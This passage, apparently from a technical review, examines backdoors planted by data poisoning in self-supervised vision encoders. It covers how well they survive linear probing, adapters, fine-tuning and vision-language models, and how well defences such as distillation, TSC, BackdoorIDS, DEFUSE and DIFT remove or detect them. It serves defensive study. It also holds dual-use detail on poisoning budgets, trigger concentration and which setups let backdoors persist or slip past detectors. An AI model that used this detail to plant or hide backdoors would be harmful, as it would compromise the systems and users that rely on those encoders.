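| Overlapping or related classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100; ImageNet to STL-10, Pets or other ImageNet classes) | CTRL: accuracy falls by 23–44 points; CorruptEncoder: 72–99% | 99–100% | Supervised BadNets: about 20% |
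| Unrelated classes (traffic signs, digits, flowers) | CorruptEncoder: 89%; CTRL: 18%; patched photographs: 1% | 85–100% | BadEncoder on digits: removed within one epoch |

Results for the frozen encoders vary mostly with the attack, not the kind of dataset change. CorruptEncoder did better on flowers than on pets, even though ImageNet has many more dogs than flowers. An attacker who targets a class in the user's task can apparently overcome a large change in subject matter. For attackers who don't know the task, the CIFAR tests are the only direct evidence here, and they cover only related classes.

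The supervised BadNets result in the last column is based on a looser definition of success. Sha and colleagues replaced the final layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier, so the attacker's original class no longer existed. They expected the trigger to send images to "the same (but random) class" and counted that as a success. If an experimenter picks the most common prediction as the target class after seeing the results, the success rate on a ten-class task is at least 10 percent, even if the trigger does nothing. A final rate of about 20 percent is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor survived than the same rate would be for a class chosen in advance.

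None of the data-poisoning studies in the table reports a result for a self-supervised encoder that a user clearly fine-tuned in full on a different dataset. Sha and colleagues tested BadEncoder on STL-10 and digits, but not on related classes such as those in CIFAR-100. The attack in *Poison-then-Hide* survived some changes of dataset, but its attacker prepares the encoder for full fine-tuning in advance.

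Full fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor more when the dataset changes more, because the encoder has more to learn. Backdoors did fade sooner after larger data changes in the supervised classifiers that Li, Bhagoji and colleagues kept updating. Fully fine-tuning CorruptEncoder's poisoned encoders on Pets, Flowers and the other ImageNet classes would be a good test of this. It would need no new pretraining, and clean encoders tuned the same way would provide the baseline.

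## Which test matches the way pretrained encoders are used?

Many users of current vision encoders never change the encoder's weights, and linear probing is a suitable test for them. Others retrain part or all of the encoder, so an attack success rate measured on a frozen encoder may be a poor measure of their own risk.

| Use | Weights the user's training changes | Does linear probing match it? |
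|---|---|---|
| Image search, nearest-neighbour matching | None | Same features, but no trained head |
| Classifier on frozen features | Head | Yes |
| Segmentation or depth estimation on frozen features | Head | Same encoder, but the head reads features for each region |
| Vision-language model with a frozen encoder | Connector and language model | Same encoder, but a very different output |
| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to the encoder | No |
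| Partial tuning | Head and some encoder layers | No |
| Full fine-tuning | Head and every encoder weight | No |

### Frozen features

Meta designed its DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders to work well without fine-tuning. A user can run each image through the encoder once, store the features, and train small heads for several tasks. In DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues describe companies that sell access to an encoder as an online service. Customers send images and get features back, so they can't fine-tune the encoder.

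Linear probing fits image search slightly less well, because image search has no head and returns the stored images whose features are closest to the query's. A poisoned encoder could return Rottweilers for a cat photo with the trigger patch on it, and a nearest-neighbour test measures that more directly than a linear head does. Segmentation differs because it needs a label for every part of the image, and a trigger that changes the feature for the whole image may not change the features of every region.

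The test dataset matters too, even when the encoder stays frozen. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, poisoned 5 percent of the pretraining data with CTRL's frequency pattern. They used nearest neighbours to classify images from the pretraining dataset and linear heads for three other datasets:

| Encoder pretrained on | ASR, same dataset | ASR, STL-10 | ASR, traffic signs | ASR, house-number digits |
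|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 26% | 42% | 63% |
| ImageNet-100 | 43% | 17% | 68% | 91% |

For the CIFAR-10 encoder, the usual test on the pretraining dataset greatly overstates the attack's success on STL-10, which has nearly the same classes. For the ImageNet-100 encoder, it understates the success on digits by half. The change of classifier may explain some of these differences. The digit results are also hard to interpret because Peng and colleagues don't report a clean-encoder baseline alongside them, and that baseline was high for BadEncoder on the same dataset.

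### Vision-language models

A vision-language model passes an encoder's features to a language model, which can then describe the image or answer questions about it. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open model from 2023, the CLIP encoder stays frozen while the language model and a small connector between the two are trained. Alibaba trained Qwen2-VL's encoder in the early stages and froze it in the last one. So an encoder used in a vision-language model may or may not still have its original pretrained weights.

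A backdoor in an image encoder can affect the output of a vision-language model when the attacker controls the encoder's weights. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder carrying BadVision, the attack from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. The attacker's chosen concept appeared in the captions of 99 percent of triggered images, although the language model was clean.

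That experiment doesn't test whether the backdoor would survive if the user also trained the encoder. It might, since the tampered CLIP encoder stayed backdoored after three epochs of clean tuning. But BadVision's attacker optimizes both the trigger and the encoder, which a data poisoner can't do.

None of the data-poisoning studies discussed here puts a poisoned encoder into a vision-language model. The mechanism could still work there, because if an image of a cat with the trigger patch gets the features of a Rottweiler, a connector trained on clean images would not have learned to treat those features as a cat's. However, LLaVA-1.5 uses features for many small regions of the image, while data-poisoning experiments usually measure only one feature for the whole image.

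### Adapters and partial freezing

Low-rank adapters let a user adapt a large encoder while training few weights. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 12,288, or about 2 percent as many. The linear example used earlier shows why having so few weights doesn't mean an adapter must leave a backdoor almost untouched.

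There, the three inputs are Rottweiler, cat and trigger, and a triggered cat scores 2 for Rottweiler and 1 for cat. Suppose the user adds an adapter of rank 1, and clean training ends with

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 & a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training on clean images never changes a, which keeps its random starting value. The adapter works well on clean images, raising the cat score of a clean cat from 1 to 2 and lowering that of a Rottweiler from 0 to −1. For the triggered cat, the Rottweiler score is still 2, and the cat score is now

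$$1 + 2(0.5 + a) = 2 + 2a.$$

The classifier now outputs "cat" if a started above zero, but the backdoor still works if a started below zero. Two users with the same clean images could therefore get opposite results because of the random starting value of a, which neither of them checked.

A higher rank averages over more random numbers, which should weaken this effect. Real encoders also use some of the same features for triggers and ordinary images. The example is only a reason to measure adapters separately, which none of the data-poisoning experiments compared here does.

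When a user freezes only part of the encoder, the backdoor's location matters. Li and colleagues trained heads at several depths of a poisoned ResNet-18 and found that the attack became much stronger in the later layers. If other poisoned encoders behave similarly, a user who freezes the early layers and trains the later ones would be changing the layers where much of the backdoor forms. That could weaken it almost as much as full fine-tuning does, but this is also a prediction.

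When attackers tamper with the weights, as in Latent Backdoor, they can put the backdoor in the layers a user will leave frozen, provided they guess those layers correctly. Attackers who only poison the data have no comparable control over where the backdoor ends up.

### Full fine-tuning in specialist fields

Medical and satellite images look very different from ordinary web photographs, so users in these fields often have more to gain from retraining every weight. For example, RETFound is an encoder for retinal images, and its developers fine-tuned the whole encoder for each diagnostic task.

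Pathology researchers, by contrast, often keep the encoder frozen. A scan of a tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so they commonly cut it into thousands of tiles, compute features for each, and train only a small network to combine them. A linear probe is a reasonable first test for that design, but not for the retinal one.

*Poison-then-Hide* provides the most relevant evidence on backdoors under full fine-tuning in these fields, using tissue and overhead images, but its attacker controlled the weights. There is no equally direct result for a hospital that fully fine-tunes an encoder pretrained on poisoned web images.

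### From 130,000 images to a billion

A test that trains the right weights may still use an encoder quite unlike the ones people download. Saha and colleagues chose ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100 partly because many experiments on larger models would have cost too much. The largest DINOv3 model has about 7 billion weights, more than 600 times as many as a ResNet-18.

The pretraining sets differ even more, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of 650 poisoned photographs would be in a larger collection:

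| Pretraining collection | Images | Share if the attacker adds 650 | Images needed to poison 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | 0.5% | 650 |
| Full ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 0.05% | 6,500 |
| DINOv2's selected images | 142 million | 0.0005% | 710,000 |
| SEER's Instagram images | 1 billion | 0.00007% | 5 million |

Saha and colleagues give SEER, an earlier Meta encoder, as an example of pretraining on images nobody has inspected. An attacker could easily place 650 photographs on the web, but would find it much harder to place 5 million that all show one kind of object.

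The poisoned share of the whole dataset is probably the wrong measure, because concentrating the trigger on one kind of object seems to matter more than poisoning many images. In another experiment, Saha and colleagues put patches on 5 percent of ImageNet-100, chosen at random from all classes. That was ten times as many images as in the targeted attack, yet average accuracy on patched test images was only about five points lower than for a clean encoder. One of the five patches they tried caused nearly two-thirds of the total drop.

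Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough to plant a backdoor even in a larger collection, where they would make up a smaller share of the data. Their experiments don't test this, because they poisoned fewer images in the same dataset, which lowered the number of poisoned images along with their share of the data and of the class. On the web, a few hundred patched Rottweilers would be mixed with a vast number of clean ones, from which the encoder could learn to recognise the breed without the patch.

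Results for models trained on captions don't fill this gap. In the Noisy Alignment work, Chen and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on 50,000 image–caption pairs, and the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time. But the model classified only 16 percent of clean images correctly, and its training set was far smaller than the 400 million pairs OpenAI used for the original CLIP. The attacker could also write captions that named the target class, which is impossible with unlabeled images.

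Curation could help or hurt the attacker. Meta's team built DINOv2's dataset by selecting web images that resembled those in trusted collections and removing near-duplicates. The deduplication might remove patched copies of photographs already in the data. But a new photograph of a Rottweiler with a small patch still looks like a Rottweiler, so the selection step might well keep it. The poisoning experiments described here start from a fixed dataset and have no selection step.

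The small number of downstream classes also makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is. On full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, including lynx and jaguar. Cats made up five of the ten most common wrong answers, led by "Egyptian cat" with 1,538 false positives and "tabby cat" with 608, out of 50,000 test images. That may be enough for an attacker who wants any cat, but it gives much less control to one who needs a particular breed.

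Some of these differences favor the attack and others hinder it, so simply lowering the laboratory success rates won't correct for them. The small experiments show that the attack can work, but not how likely a particular public encoder is to contain a working backdoor.

### Distillation and its price

A careful user can try to clean the encoder before building anything on it. In the distillation test by Saha and colleagues, the poisoned encoder computed how similar each clean image was to a set of reference images, and the student network learned to reproduce that pattern of similarities. The fewer clean images the student had, the more accuracy it lost:

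| Clean images used, as a share of ImageNet-100 | False positives with trigger | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1,683 | 50.1% | 31.8% |
| 25% | 38 | 44.6% | 42.0% |
| 10% | 45 | 38.3% | 35.7% |
| 5% | 54 | 32.1% | 29.4% |

With a quarter of the dataset, about 32,000 images, the student makes 35 false positives on images without the trigger, and the patch adds very few. With 5 percent of the data, the student is less accurate on patched images than the poisoned encoder was, so training the student reduced accuracy more than the trigger did.

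Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off for Noisy Alignment. Both teams trained linear heads on frozen distilled encoders. Users might recover some of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the encoders, but neither team tested that.

### Cleaning the encoder through weight symmetry

Peng and colleagues' method, TSC, usually costs less accuracy than distillation did. It relies on the fact that reordering the neurons within a layer, and the connections to the next layer to match, doesn't change what a network computes. The method makes a reordered copy of the suspect encoder that behaves identically but has very different weights. It then connects the original weights, θ_A, to the copy's, θ_B, by a curve:

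$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\theta_M + t^2\theta_B.$$

The user trains the middle point, θ_M, on clean images with the original pretraining loss, so that encoders along the curve work well on ordinary pictures. Nothing in that training preserves the response to the trigger. For self-supervised encoders, Peng and colleagues pick the point t = 0.25, where the weights are 56 percent original, 38 percent middle point and 6 percent copy. They then reorder the result to match the original encoder and train a second curve between the two, which restores some of the lost accuracy. They run the whole procedure twice.

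Their mathematical argument is weaker than their results. It proves that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered images, but the loss itself doesn't have to rise with the bound.

Against CTRL, a data-poisoning attack, the method reduced the success rate to below 8 percent on all eight combinations of pretraining and test data. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.4 points, and the method used only 5 percent of the clean training data. Every test used a frozen encoder with either nearest neighbours or a linear head.

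Cleaning can also lower the accuracy of an encoder that has no backdoor, which matters to users who don't know whether theirs is poisoned. TSC lowered the accuracy of such encoders by 3 to 7 points. The loss can be much larger depending on which clean images are used. Peng and colleagues cleaned a tampered CLIP encoder with photographs and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Accuracy without a trained head rose from 71 to 75 percent on Pascal VOC, which has similar photographs, but fell from 70 to 42 percent on CIFAR-10.

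Cleaning methods designed for supervised classifiers can do even more damage. Peng and colleagues applied two of them, I-BAU and SAU, to a BadEncoder-style encoder and its linear classifier together, using 5 percent of the downstream training data. On STL-10, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate to 12 percent and SAU reduced it to 7 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 77 percent to 30 percent with I-BAU and 22 percent with SAU. Users who already retrain every weight could try super-fine-tuning instead, though the evidence for it comes from supervised classifiers.

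### Checking each image as it arrives

A defender can also leave the encoder unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 squares and hides them one at a time in random order. As more squares disappear, a clean image's features change gradually, while a triggered image's features barely change until the trigger stops working, then jump. BackdoorIDS groups similar features together and flags the image if they form more than one group.

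With BadEncoder, this lowered the attack success rate from 99 to 5 percent. In the LLaVA-1.5 test, it lowered the rate from 99 to 3 percent and added about 3 seconds to a captioning step that took about 10. The main drawback is false alarms. Across five tests, the program flagged 17 to 28 percent of clean images. Huang and colleagues count these as errors, which reduces measured accuracy with BadEncoder from 79 to 66 percent.

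False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, and the program flags 96 percent of triggered images and 17 percent of clean ones, only about one flagged image in 1,800 carries a trigger. Reviewing every flagged image by hand would be impractical in most settings.

All five tests used weight-tampering attacks on encoders whose weights stayed fixed. Poisoned encoders might be harder to protect this way, because their triggered images can keep more of their original features and so make a smaller jump. Consistent with this, the backdoor from DRUPE, the weight-tampering attack that spreads out triggered images, worked on 90 percent of the triggered images the program caught but only 49 percent of those it missed.

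DEFUSE covers both threat models. Chen and colleagues train an image generator to reconstruct a picture from the suspect encoder's features, then use DINOv2 to compare the reconstruction with the original. If the encoder maps a cat image with a trigger patch to the features of a banana, the generator tends to produce a banana, and the mismatch exposes the trigger.

DEFUSE caught 85 percent of triggered images from the original patch attack, 76 percent from CTRL and 93 percent from BadEncoder. The tests appear to use equal numbers of clean and triggered images, because detectors that fail score about 0.5, which would be chance with an equal split. If so, DEFUSE flagged 8 to 23 percent of clean images, depending on the attack. It also worked on chest X-rays, where it caught 87 percent of triggered images and flagged 17 percent of clean ones, even though its generator was fine-tuned only on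 ImageNet photographs.

Chen and colleagues also tested DEFUSE on frozen encoders, with linear heads or CLIP's text matching. A user who fine-tunes the encoder would probably have to retrain the generator too, because it was trained on the old features. BackdoorIDS needs no such training, but a fine-tuned encoder may respond differently when squares of the image are hidden, so the user would need to recheck BackdoorIDS's settings.

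### What only the developer can do

Removing poisoned images before or during pretraining avoids many of these drawbacks, but it requires access to the pretraining data. Removing only some of the poisoned images may barely reduce the attack's success rate. When Chen and colleagues used DEFUSE to filter a dataset poisoned with the patch attack, it removed 44 percent of the poisoned images, and the attack's success rate after new pretraining was 49 percent instead of 51. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised the share removed to 99.8 percent. The attack then succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, with no loss of accuracy.

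Filters built for one trigger design can also fail on another. The patch-search defence by Tejankar and colleagues deleted 38,710 images (nearly a third of the dataset) when tested against Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, but it caught only 46 percent of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 61 percent of the time.

*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues) intervenes partway through pretraining. It searches for unusually dense groups of features and uses ten clean, labeled images per class to separate poisoned groups from ordinary ones. It then trains the encoder to spread the poisoned images apart and resumes pretraining without them. Against the CTRL attack on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the attack's success rate fell from 99 to 2 percent and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On ImageNet-100, the success rate fell to about 5 percent or less and accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points.

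The step that spreads the features apart matters a great deal. Without it, the CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 86 percent of the time, even though the program had found the poisoned images and excluded them from the rest of training. Continued pretraining on clean images alone updated every weight but did not undo what the encoder had already learned.
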